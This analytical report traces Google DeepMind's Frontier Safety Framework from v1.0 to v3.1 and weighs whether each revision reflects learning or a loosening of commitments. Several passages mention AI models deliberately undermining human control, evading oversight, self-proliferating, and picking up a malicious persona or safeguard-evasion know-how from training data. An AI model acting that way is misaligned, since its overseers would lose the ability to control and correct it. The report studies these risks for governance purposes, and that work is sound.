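# What Google DeepMind said it learned from the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework

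## The May 2024 framework and its three revisions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a set of protocols for detecting when an AI model has become able to contribute to severe harm, and for deciding how to respond. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, published the first version on 17 May 2024. It has revised the document three times since, and broadly attributes the changes to what it learned from research and from running the process on real models. Some of the changes instead look like a company loosening promises that had become awkward, and some look like a response to summits and laws. Assessing these explanations requires knowing what the May 2024 text contained.

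### What a frontier safety framework is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In a frontier safety framework, a developer writes down in advance which abilities would make such a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The developer promises to add safeguards if a later model turns out to have a dangerous ability, but it does not have to restrict its current models.

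Google DeepMind was early to publish a framework of this kind, but Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs. Google DeepMind cited both and described its own as a first attempt to put "Responsible Capability Scaling" into practice. By the time the framework reached its third version, twelve developers had published such documents, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, the research organisation that produced the survey, had advised Google DeepMind on the first version of its framework.

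Google DeepMind published the framework on a Friday, and the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, opened the following Tuesday. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would discuss the framework there. Google then joined fifteen other companies in promising to publish a safety framework, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Google DeepMind did not say that it published that week because of the summit, but it is hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

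The summit explains the framework's timing better than its design. In the company's launch post, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) traced the design to research already under way on dangerous capabilities, including a set of tests the company's safety team had tried out on its own models.

### From threat to safeguard in v1.0

For the first version, v1.0, Google DeepMind's researchers analyzed threats by working out the main paths through which a model could cause harm in each area of high risk. They then identified the minimum ability a model would need to play its part in one of those paths. The company called this a critical capability level, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also counted abilities that someone could foreseeably draw out of the model by fine-tuning (further training on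 a narrower task) or scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools and act in steps).

Version 1.0 has seven of these levels in four domains:

- **Autonomy.** One level: a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- **Biosecurity.** Two levels: a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and one that helps an expert develop a new one.
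- **Cybersecurity.** Two levels: a model that can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and one that enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks, for example on national infrastructure.
- **Machine learning research and development (ML R&D).** Two levels: a model that could greatly speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and one that could automate the whole of it at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

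In all four domains, the company was mainly worried about people misusing a model. Version 1.0 did not cover the risk of a model acting against its operators of its own accord.

For the first biosecurity level, Google DeepMind reasoned that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they don't know which agents could do great harm or how to obtain and misuse them. A language model could close that gap by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. A model therefore reaches this critical capability level when it significantly increases a non-expert's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means", so a model that merely repeats what an amateur could find elsewhere does not reach it. The company did not quantify "significantly", and it has to infer from tests whether a model has reached the level, because nobody can directly observe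 what a malicious stranger could do with the model.

Those tests are the early warning evaluations, which measure how close a model is to a critical capability level. Each set has a "pass" condition, and passing means that the model may reach the level before the next round of testing. The company planned to test at intervals defined by growth in computing power and by months of fine-tuning, so the pass condition has to sit far enough below the level to cover whatever a model might gain in between. Ordinary tests are poor at measuring that distance, because a model that fails a task every time scores zero whether it is one improvement away from success or ten. Dragan and colleagues pointed to work on this problem by the company's researchers, which included methods for estimating how near a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and predictions from expert forecasters.

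Google DeepMind did not specify the tests. Albergotti found little technical detail in the document about how the tests would work, and thought it an open question whether the technology existed to make the framework succeed.

Once a model passes a set of early warning evaluations, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan based on the test results and its analysis of the level in question. It also considers other risks identified in the review and the setting in which it plans to release the model. The company said that if the right safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests.

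The safeguards come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft, since a thief who has the weights can strip out any protection that the developer trained in. Version 1.0 grades them from 0 to 4. Deployment mitigations are safeguards on a model in use, and these have four levels:

- At level 0, the company applies its ordinary safety training and filters.
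- At level 1, it adds the full range of industry safeguards against the specific dangerous ability, and has testers attack them from time to time.
- At level 2, it sets a target for how well the safeguards must hold up, and releases the model only after a team of testers has shown that they meet it.
- At level 3, it must be highly confident that nobody can reach the ability at all. Google DeepMind conceded that how to do this was still an open research problem.

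### What v1.0 left open

Google DeepMind called the framework "exploratory", said that it rested on preliminary research, and expected it to change substantially. This makes it harder to treat a later change in itself as a broken promise. It also makes it easy for the company to say later that it learned something, because it had said in advance that it would.

The company also did not claim to be following the whole framework yet. It aimed to have it in place by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to become real. In the launch post, Dragan and colleagues described those risks as beyond the reach of the models of the day. The second edition came out on 4 February 2025, about when the company was due to finish implementing v1.0, so any practical experience behind it came from months when that work was still under way.

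Finally, v1.0 lists seven capability levels, five grades of security and four levels of deployment mitigation, but it does not match the capability levels to the safeguards. Google DeepMind left that to future work. If a model could coach an amateur through a biological attack, a reader of v1.0 would know that the company would make a plan, but not which grade of protection the model would get. An outsider could therefore have noticed if the company failed to test or plan, but would have struggled to tell if it applied too weak a safeguard.

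### The four editions

The company's safety page, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety*, lists four editions.

| Edition | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Seven critical capability levels in four domains, with no safeguards assigned to them |
| v2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Security levels matched to the misuse levels; a section on deceptive alignment; autonomy domain removed |
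| v3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation; review of large internal deployments at the ML R&D levels |
| v3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels; misalignment merged with ML R&D; stronger security for the misuse levels |

The framework's v2.0 defines deceptive alignment as the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Later editions use the term "misalignment". Harmful manipulation is the misuse of a model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing large-scale harm.

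Every edition happens to have seven levels, though two of the seven in v3.1 are of the new, lower kind. The levels themselves changed considerably. For example, in v2.0 the biosecurity level for amateurs became a single level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the level for experts disappeared.

Google DeepMind explained each of the first two revisions in a separate post. For v3.1, the newest edition, it only added a short note to the v3.0 post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), so it has given fewer reasons for v3.1 than for any earlier edition.

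Version 3.1 still appears to be current. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) found that it was the newest edition listed on 23 September 2026. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed critical and tracked levels separately, the pairing that v3.1 introduced. There was no sign of a newer edition by early December.

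### The vocabulary of the later editions

Critical capability levels and early warning evaluations have kept roughly their original meaning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* v2.0 (February 2025) renamed the "pass" condition the "alert threshold". This is a result, set below a critical capability level, which shows that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. By v3.1 (2026), the result no longer has to be a test score, and expert judgement and other information can also count towards it.

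Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which, like alert thresholds, sit below critical levels. A model that crosses an alert threshold may be harmless today, but the dangerous ability could arrive soon. A model reaches a tracked level when what it can already do could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. For example, a model that does worryingly well on biology tests may cross an alert threshold without being of real use to an attacker. If it can already help people with modest resources towards an attack that would do significant harm, it has reached the tracked level for biological weapons.

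The line between "significant" and "severe" is unclear. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new tier but objected that the company had not explained the distinction in practice. The objection is serious because the two definitions for these weapons differ in little else.

The last term, safety case, means a reviewable argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. It might draw on how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely the company will release the model, and what people can already do with rival models. In v1.0, safety cases appeared only in the second level of deployment mitigations. In v2.0, Google DeepMind required one before the general release of a model that had reached any misuse level. In v3.0, published in September as the *Frontier Safety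 Framework* (2025), it extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that had reached an ML R&D level. A model that has reached only a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a safety case.

### Learning and repositioning

In this report, a revision counts as *learning* if something the company found out after May 2024 explains it, such as a test result, a better analysis of how an attack would unfold, or the discovery that a rule did not work in practice. It counts as *repositioning* if changed rules, rivals, costs or public standing explain it better than any new finding does. The distinction is about the cause of a change, not whether the change was for the better. A company can drop a safeguard after learning that it is pointless, or adopt a good one under legal pressure.

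The removal of the autonomy domain in v2.0 could reflect both learning and competitive pressure. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk, and that its threat models suggested no heightened deployment safeguards would be necessary against people misusing an autonomous model. This reason counts as learning because the company had updated its threat models since v1.0. But the removal also left it with one fewer misuse risk to test for and guard against, which a company under competitive pressure might welcome regardless of its threat models. The footnote doesn't include the analysis behind its conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

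Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that its framework did not yet link capability levels to safeguards, so it did not need to discover anything to start filling that gap nine months later. If it did learn something here, the lesson must be in its reasons for choosing one security level over another.

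## Google DeepMind's account of what it learned

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a list of lessons from v1.0. Its account is scattered across footnotes, two announcement posts, a change log, and statements elsewhere by the framework's developers. In a few places the company gives a reason for a particular change, but more often it cites its experience in general terms.

### The case at its strongest

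Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, gave the most favourable account. Both are safety researchers at the company, and Rohin Shah helped develop v1.0 and v2.0. They credit the framework with keeping Google alert to severe risks and with getting work on safeguards started well before anyone needed them. They give the example of probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to a live product means changing many parts of the software that runs Gemini, so a company that waited for a dangerous model before starting would probably finish too late. They also say that v2.0 substantially strengthened the framework, and that work once done largely by their own team now involves many teams across Google.

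This is decent evidence that the framework changed what Google did, but weaker evidence that Google then revised the framework because of that experience. If anything, the story about probes supports the idea, already in v1.0, of testing early enough to leave time to respond.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, Shah argued more generally that a developer shouldn't bind itself to a fixed list of actions, because research keeps changing which ones look best. Wiblin recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, and Shah was giving personal views. A few years earlier, many safety researchers wanted to put more alignment research into models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering that material out, because a model might pick up the persona of a malicious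 AI from it, or learn how to evade the safeguards that researchers are planning. A company that had promised to include the data would now be stuck with a policy its own researchers thought harmful.

The example shows why a safety framework ought to change over time, but it concerns training data, and Shah did not offer a comparable reversal from the framework itself. The company's thinking on one part of the framework that Shah did discuss had not changed since v1.0. If the alert threshold is far enough below the dangerous level, a test on the previous model, or one from a month ago, is good enough. Shah therefore thought it a mistake to insist on testing for dangerous abilities before each release, because launch schedules push testers to work fast. Yet by v3.1, four months later, Google DeepMind's stated procedure was to assess every new frontier model before its first external release,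 with an exception for low-risk releases. Shah's colleagues may have disagreed with him, but it is still hard to describe that rule as something the safety team learned.

### From deployment tiers to a single process

Google DeepMind was more specific about why it scrapped the four levels of deployment mitigation. The important step in the old scheme was from level 1 to level 2, where safeguards first had to meet a target before release, namely keeping incidents below a preset number. It also wanted some protection at level 2 against misuse by its own staff, such as automatic logging of large internal deployments.

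In v2.0, a single process applies to every misuse level:

1. The company develops the safeguards and the safety case together, testing and revising as it goes.
2. A corporate governance body reviews the safety case, and the model goes on general release only if that body finds it adequate.
3. After release, the company keeps updating the safety case as testers attack the safeguards and its threat models change.

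In a footnote, Google DeepMind explained that it had derived this process from the old level 2. It said the process "extends naturally" to the risks that would have needed level 3 and is worth applying to all critical capability levels. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that accompanied v2.0, the company wrote that it believed every critical capability warranted this much care.

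The point about level 3 holds up. A separate tier isn't strictly necessary, because a safety case can defend a claim as strict as the danger requires. For a moderate danger, the company might argue that successful misuse will be rare. For an extreme one, it would have to argue that nobody can access the ability at all, which is what level 3 required. But removing the tier also removed any instruction to make the stricter argument. In v2.0, a safety case has to show that the company has minimised severe risks "to an appropriate level", and the governance body decides what is appropriate.

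Applying the process to every level also looks like a tightening, since a model that would have received level 1 treatment now needs a reviewed argument before general release. How much of a tightening is impossible to say, because v1.0 never assigned any ability to level 1. The company kept the structure of the old level 2 but dropped some of what made it demanding, including the incident limit fixed in advance. In v2.0, it mentions attacks by testers only as part of the review after release, although by v3.1 they are back among its examples of testing beforehand. It also dropped the logging of internal use from the misuse process. It later gave a reason for relying on less here, saying in v3.1 that background checks, access restrictions and similar baseline controls were enough to deal with misuse by insiders.

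Google DeepMind did not say what led it to the judgement "worth applying", so it is unclear whether this was something it learned from v1.0. A plausible explanation is the variety of its products. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, wrote during the pilot of v1.0 that matching capability levels to safeguards was a key area of their work, and that Google uses frontier models in many different products, where a smaller developer may have one chatbot and one interface for programmers. This variety would soon have caused difficulty for anyone trying to assign a single tier to each ability, because the right safeguards for a model inside a consumer product may not suit the same model when a business builds on it. The v2.0 process, which the company described as allowing "iterative and flexible tailoring", fits that explanation.

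But this is a reconstruction. Google DeepMind had already warned in v1.0 that its tiers were illustrative and would need tailoring to different uses, so the pilot may have mostly confirmed what the company already suspected.

The better evidence that Google DeepMind learned something is that it departed from its own plan. In v1.0, it said it would match capability levels to the security and deployment levels described there. It did this for security but replaced the deployment levels altogether, which suggests that someone at the company changed their mind about them between May 2024 and February 2025.

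### Removing the autonomy domain

Google DeepMind also departed from the plan when it removed the autonomy domain. Its footnote gives two reasons for the removal, and the one about misuse is the stronger. In v1.0, the company thought that a bad actor with an autonomous model could do harm in many ways, without the usual limits on resources, and that the risks could be large and hard to predict. Nine months later, it saw no need for heightened deployment safeguards against such misuse. This change of view about how harm would happen is the closest thing to a stated finding in the company's explanations of its revisions.

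The other reason, the overlap with the new misalignment section, is less convincing. The levels in that section concern whether a model can understand its situation and get past oversight. A model could be good at that and bad at acquiring resources and sustaining copies of itself, or the reverse. The company also had ways to tell these abilities apart. Allan Dafoe, its director of frontier safety and governance, told 80,000 Hours that it had run separate tests of "self-proliferation" and "self-reasoning" on Gemini 1.0.

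A reasonable defence is that a model must evade its operators before it can spread against their wishes, so measuring stealth catches the danger at a necessary step. This works for a model running on Google's own computers. It helps much less when a criminal has stolen the model and wants it to spread, and for that case the company is relying entirely on its unpublished threat models.

Shah and Farquhar complicate the defence further. The footnote depends on the overlap between misalignment and autonomy, but they emphasise the difference when they claim that Google DeepMind was the first company to include a section on misalignment in a framework of this kind. They consider the two distinct, though overlapping.

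The security part of the footnote is also odd. The company judged that an autonomous model would need protection at about level 2 on the security scale of the research organisation RAND. In v2.0, it recommended the same protection for weapons and for both cyber levels, all of which stayed in the framework, so security can't explain why the company removed autonomy.

Read together, the two footnotes make the removal of the autonomy level look less arbitrary. Google DeepMind could have kept the level under the old tiers and assigned it ordinary filters, but the new process requires a full safety case and a review for every misuse level. If the company believed that autonomous models needed no extra safeguards against misuse, keeping the level would have meant going through that process for little benefit. The company does not draw this connection itself.

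### Appeals to experience

Google DeepMind was vaguer elsewhere about what it had learned. In its February 2025 post, the company said it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government, and had used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. It presented v2.0 as the result of this work.

The acknowledgements support the claim about collaboration. In v1.0 the company thanked one outside organisation, METR. In v2.0 it thanked seven, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute, as well as several independent researchers. It did not say what any of them changed. The claim about Gemini 2.0 is harder to assess, because the company did not mention a test result, a failed procedure or a near miss that led to a revision. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, mentions the recent update to the framework, but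 its remark about "what we're learning" concerns Google's general AI Principles.

In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues said that v3.0 incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions". They did not list the lessons. They did give reasons for particular changes:

- **Manipulation.** The new level built on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people.
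- **Internal deployment.** Models that are very good at AI research will probably end up helping to build other AI systems. They could therefore cause harm inside the company, before any public release.
- **Definitions.** The company sharpened its capability levels to pick out the threats that deserve the strictest governance.

These are real reasons, and the one about internal deployment is persuasive. But researchers could have reached it by thinking through how harm might occur, without having used v1.0 or v2.0. The post doesn't connect the lessons from implementation to any specific change.

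Flynn and colleagues also credited "evolving best practices". In an 80,000 Hours interview released in February 2025 but recorded while v1.0 was still current, Dafoe called the company's approach a "first best guess" at how to govern frontier systems. Dafoe also said it would be bad for every company to keep its own framework, and that they needed to converge on a common standard. On that view, the company intended from the start to borrow from rivals. The post doesn't show whether it borrowed practices because they worked better, which would count as learning, or because outsiders had come to expect them, which would be repositioning.

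Google DeepMind explains the changes in v3.1 even less. The change log has six entries and gives a reason only for stronger security, which is meant to protect against insiders and attackers not backed by a state. In its short note on v3.1, the company says the tracked levels will help it spot less extreme risks sooner. These statements give the purpose of the changes but don't explain why the company made them in April 2026 and not two years earlier.

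Even so, parts of v3.1 seem to draw on experience of running the process. One problem would have been deciding which of many versions of a model to test. The company now starts with a simpler check on each new version, based on factors such as its size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks. It carries out a full assessment only if the version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgement that its risks were acceptable. Shah and Farquhar describe a similar use for a single measure of overall AI ability that they had worked on with the research group Epoch AI. The measure was mainly meant to track whether progress was speeding up, but they found it useful for deciding which models most needed assessment. This lesson is small but specific and believable, and it appears in a blog post, not in the framework's change log.

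V3.1 also gives a sensible reason for changing the lower ML R&D level, though the reason does not depend on experience with the framework. In v2.0, a model reached that level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. By v3.1, it has to have done so. Most tests need a margin for error because outsiders might work harder than the company's testers to draw a dangerous ability out of a model. But Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself, so it can treat its own rate of progress as evidence.

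A fuller record may exist inside the company. In v3.1, Google DeepMind commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, drawing where necessary on evaluation results and its record of following its own rules. The assessment goes to corporate governance bodies, but the company does not promise to publish it.

### What the company had already planned

Google DeepMind ended v1.0 with a list of future work, which it wrote before it had used the framework. Comparing its later claims about what it learned with this list is another way to test them.

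| Listed in v1.0 as future work | What followed |
|---|---|
| Match capability levels to security and deployment levels | Done for security in v2.0; a single process replaced the deployment levels |
| Misaligned AI | New section in v2.0 |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Joined with biological risks in v2.0 |
| Higher capability levels in existing domains | None by v3.1, which added lower, tracked levels instead |
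| Policies for alerting outside bodies | In v2.0, an aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |

Much of what v2.0 covers was therefore already on the company's agenda in May 2024. By then it was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that they were already working on how misalignment might lead to harm. The company decided to take up these subjects before it had any experience with the framework, so that experience can't be the reason for the decision.

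Practice can still shape planned work. Google DeepMind knew in 2024 that it wanted to cover misaligned AI, but it still had to decide what abilities to measure and what to do about them. Practice could also shape how it defined weapons risks. In v1.0, the lower biological level applied if a model could help a non-expert develop a known threat. In v2.0, the criterion became whether a model could help someone with few resources follow scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. This change shifts the focus from expertise to resources and sets a clearer standard for harm. Testers could plausibly have arrived at the new wording after struggling with the old one.

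I think that reply is right, but it means any lessons must be in the details of the thresholds, which the company explained least. Google DeepMind said in v2.0 that it had updated its capability levels and threat models, but it did not explain what was wrong with the old ones, except for autonomy. For instance, it gave no reason for dropping the biological level for experts.

Changes that were not on the list are more informative, because the company can't have made them just to carry out a plan. Manipulation is the most interesting of these because it became a new domain in v3.0. By 2024, the company had already tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception. Dafoe said the model scored 3 out of 5, on an admittedly subjective scale, which was higher than in any of the other three areas discussed. So the company already knew that its models could be persuasive. If it learned something that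 justified the new level, it was probably about how persuasion could lead to severe harm.

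## The case that the revisions loosened earlier commitments

Google DeepMind explained so few of its revisions that they can be read less charitably, as a way to make its promises easier to keep. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compares the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its largest concern about that year's revisions was that all three companies had stepped back from earlier safety commitments.

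The comparison criticizes Google DeepMind on two points. The company said only that it might pause deployment or development, whereas OpenAI pledged to halt training of any model at the most dangerous level in its own framework. Google DeepMind also made some of its measures depend on whether rivals adopted them. The comparison treated v2.0 as the current edition, although v3.0 was already out when the comparison was last updated in October 2025. By then, the company had also dropped the sentence saying it might pause.

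### How firm v1.0 was

Whether Google DeepMind loosened its commitments depends partly on how much it had originally promised, and critics in 2024 thought it had promised very little. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, called v1.0 "weak and unambitious", agreeing with an earlier review by Zach Stein-Perlman, who had noticed that the word "commit" did not appear in the framework.

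Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, also thought the capability levels were far too high. The single autonomy level, for example, described an ability that OpenAI's policy of the time would have treated as a reason to stop training. Mowshowitz objected that the company had listed grades of safeguard without any plan for when to use them, but still considered an incomplete framework much better than none because outsiders could see and criticise the plan.

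Some of this criticism is now out of date. In v2.0, for instance, Google DeepMind matched the misuse levels to security levels and added a section on misaligned AI, whose absence Mowshowitz had also noted. Stein-Perlman's observation still matters because it makes the charge of loosening harder to prove. If v1.0 was a statement of aims, the company could lower those aims later without breaking a commitment.

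*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* also claims that Google DeepMind reduced its safeguards for some weapons and cyber abilities after finding the original requirements excessive. This claim has the same problem, because V1.0 did not attach safeguards to any ability and so had no requirements to reduce.

### The wording compared

What can be compared is how much each edition gave an outsider to check.

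| Subject | v1.0 | v2.0 | v3.0 | v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | "would put on hold" deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" | Plan "may involve" a hold | No such sentence | No such sentence |
| When to test | An aim of "every 6x in effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning | "regularly" | At first external release, then after "a material increase in performance" | Before first external release, then after gains that could "materially undermine" the earlier judgement |
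| Lower ML R&D level | "Could significantly accelerate AI research", e.g. 3X algorithmic progress | "Can or has been used", e.g. 2x AI progress | "Has been used", with no figure | As in v3.0 |
| Biological threats from experts | Help for "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | No such level | No such level | No such level |
| Automated cyberattacks | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" | "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks | No such level | No such level |
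| Who reviews | No body named | Three councils named | "appropriate governance function" | As in v3.0 |
| Deployments that need a reviewed safety case | Only those under the second level of deployment mitigations or above | "general availability" releases | All external releases; large internal deployments at the ML R&D levels | All external releases; "high-risk" internal deployments at the ML R&D levels |
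| Revising the framework | "reviewed periodically" | Reviewed "periodically" | "updated at least once a year" | "reviewed at least once a year" |

Google DeepMind dropped most of the framework's numbers and its explicit commitment to put development on hold, but it also required reviews before more kinds of release. The argument that the revisions loosened its commitments is therefore strong for training and much weaker for release.

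### Pausing

Mowshowitz read the sentence about pausing in v1.0 as a promise to halt, but the company could have satisfied it with extra testing instead.

The end of the sentence was firmer. There, the company said both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level without appropriate security, and that no model at such a level was deployed without appropriate deployment safeguards. The company could choose how to achieve this, but it had specified the result.

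In v2.0, Google DeepMind changed a hold to something a response plan "may involve" and dropped the statement about the result. In v3.0, it dropped the hold too. It did not explain either change.

This matters less for releases than for development. From v2.0 on, a governance body has to approve the safety case before general release, so a model with inadequate safeguards should stay unreleased whether or not anyone calls that a pause. But under v3.0 and v3.1, a model that has reached a misuse level can remain in development without deployment safeguards, as long as the security around its weights is adequate.

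Suppose a half-trained model can help someone build a biological weapon, and Google DeepMind's security is below the recommended level. Under v1.0, the company would already have missed its aim of having the security ready before the model gained this capability, and pausing training would be the obvious response. Under v2.0, pausing would be an option. Under v3.1, training can continue if the company judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. The text implies that training should stop if the security is inadequate, but the company never says that it would stop.

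Another change in v3.1 also supports this case. Google DeepMind says it may decide on specific safeguards when a model reaches a capability level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. This resembles Shah's argument against binding a developer to a fixed list of actions, and it is reasonable up to a point. But the company originally aimed to have security in place before a model reached the level, and a safeguard that takes a year to build will not be ready in time if the company chooses it only when the model gets there.

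The other change allows a response plan to include updating an alert threshold that a model has crossed, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This will sometimes be right, because a threshold can trigger too early. But a company under pressure to release a model could also respond to an alert by changing the threshold, and v3.1 does not require it to tell anyone outside the company.

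### The testing schedule

Google DeepMind originally aimed to test its models at each sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and algorithmic progress into one number. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

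Mowshowitz thought this interval too wide. At the time, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every twofold one. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would have required six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Testing less often depends more heavily on abilities improving smoothly as models grow, since a sudden jump could carry a model past the dangerous level between tests. Mowshowitz also saw no reason to expect that scheduling fine-tuning tests by the calendar would reliably catch problems.

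The word "regularly" in v2.0 is looser than any of these schedules. Google DeepMind also said it intended to test any of its most powerful models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities, but it never defined "exceptional".

The rule in v3.0 is harder to judge, because it ties testing to different events. For released models, it may be stricter than the original. If an update made a released model much better after two months, using twice the effective compute, v3.0 would require a new assessment, while v1.0 would not have required a test at that point. Outsiders also have a better chance of noticing a missed test, because they can see when a company releases a model but can't see its effective compute.

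The change loosens the schedule for models that stay inside the company. The v1.0 schedule was tied to training, so it applied whether or not Google planned to release a model. In v3.0 and v3.1, the company still says that it assesses risk at various points during development, but the only fixed point is the first external release. A laboratory could use a very capable model internally for months before that release.

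Version 3.1 adds the condition that a gain must be large enough to undermine the earlier judgement. This may make little practical difference, because v3.0 already allowed Google DeepMind to skip steps where an earlier assessment still held.

The revisions also stopped specifying the size of the safety margin, which is a less noticeable loss. In v1.0, Google DeepMind wanted tests that a model would pass while it was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the dangerous level. In v3.1, it describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than critical levels and gives no figure. The old margin may have been wrong. After a year of testing models, the company could well have found that effective compute predicted dangerous abilities badly, and dropping the figure would then reflect something it had learned. But Google DeepMind has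 not said that it found this.

### The ML R&D threshold

The lower ML R&D level went from an example of "3X" in v1.0 to "2x" in v2.0, but the smaller number does not necessarily mean a stricter threshold, because the two figures measure different things. The "3X" refers to algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods so that the same computing power produces a more capable model. The "2x" refers to AI progress as a whole, which also comes from using more computing power and more data.

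A rough calculation shows how the figures relate. Let *a* be the share of all AI progress that comes from better algorithms. If that part triples and everything else continues at its old pace, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − *a*) + 3*a* = 1 + 2*a*.

If algorithms account for half of progress, tripling algorithmic progress exactly doubles overall progress, so the two thresholds are equivalent. If they account for 30%, tripling algorithmic progress speeds up overall progress by only 1.6 times, so the v2.0 threshold is harder to reach than the old one. At 70%, the factor is 2.4 and the v2.0 threshold is easier to reach. Without an estimate of *a*, the share of progress that comes from algorithms, nobody can say whether the company raised or lowered the threshold.

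V2.0 was better in one respect, because it measured acceleration against the rates of 2020 to 2024. In v3.0, Google DeepMind removed the figure and replaced those years with "historical rates". If AI progress keeps getting faster, the company could compare progress under a new model with a recent period that earlier models had already sped up, and find little change.

The change of tense matters more than the loss of the number. In v1.0, a model reached the level if it *could* greatly accelerate research when widely used. In v2.0, a model qualified if it could do this or had done it. In v3.0 and v3.1, the acceleration must have already happened. The company's argument for treating its own research progress as evidence is fair, but it supports using that evidence alongside a test of ability and doesn't justify requiring actual acceleration.

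The new tense also creates a timing problem. In v3.1, the company requires a reviewed safety case before it puts a model at this level to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. But a model reaches this level only after people have used it to speed up AI research, so on a literal reading the review would come after the use it is supposed to precede.

Google DeepMind probably disagrees with this reading. In v3.0, it said it would consider whether a model "has met or will meet" a critical level, and alert thresholds exist to give advance notice. But this makes the safeguard depend on a forecast, whereas in v1.0 it depended directly on the model's ability.

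In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, although it found that some parts of the work were becoming automated. Under v3.1, the lack of such acceleration is enough to put a model below the lower level. The company would also have had to consider, under v1.0, what the model could do if a leading laboratory used it more widely.

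The upper ML R&D level moved in the opposite direction. In v1.0, a model reached that level only if it could automate all AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. In v2.0, the cost only had to be competitive with that of people who had AI tools. From v3.0 on, the model must be able to do the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It is unclear whether "any" means one team or every team. But the cost condition is easier to meet than in v1.0, so the company's strongest security recommendation would apply sooner.

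### The levels that disappeared

Google DeepMind said it included a biology level for experts in v1.0 because a model might help a trained scientist enhance one of the very few biological agents that could cause harm of exceptional magnitude, or discover another as harmful. The single weapons level in v2.0 concerned actors with few resources.

That description could still cover some experts, such as a lone scientist with a doctorate and little money. But the company dropped well-equipped experts, who are the most likely to be able to create something new. In v3.0, it extended the level to actors with medium resources, which restores some of the earlier coverage but still leaves out well-funded programmes.

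The cyber-autonomy level stayed in the framework longer. Google DeepMind widened it in v2.0, so that a drastic fall in the cost of an attack could meet it without full automation. The company was concerned that individuals with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, and that cheap automation would let them do so at scale. Google DeepMind then removed the level in v3.0, without a footnote like the one that accompanied the removal of the autonomy domain.

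Flynn and colleagues came closest to explaining the change when they said they had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. That reasoning implies that automated attacks on weak targets are only a nuisance, but many small attacks can add up to severe harm. The remaining cyber level concerns "high impact" attacks. The company's examples of these in v2.0 were attacks on well-defended organisations and on national infrastructure, and an automated campaign against thousands of small clinics does not obviously fit among them.

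The remaining cyber level also lost its numerical threshold. In v2.0, a model had to cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In v3.0, it has to provide "sufficient" help to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. However, the company also tightened the baseline for measuring that help. It changed from an attacker using the AI tools of 2024 to one with no generative AI, so help that the 2024 tools already gave now counts.

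### Accountability

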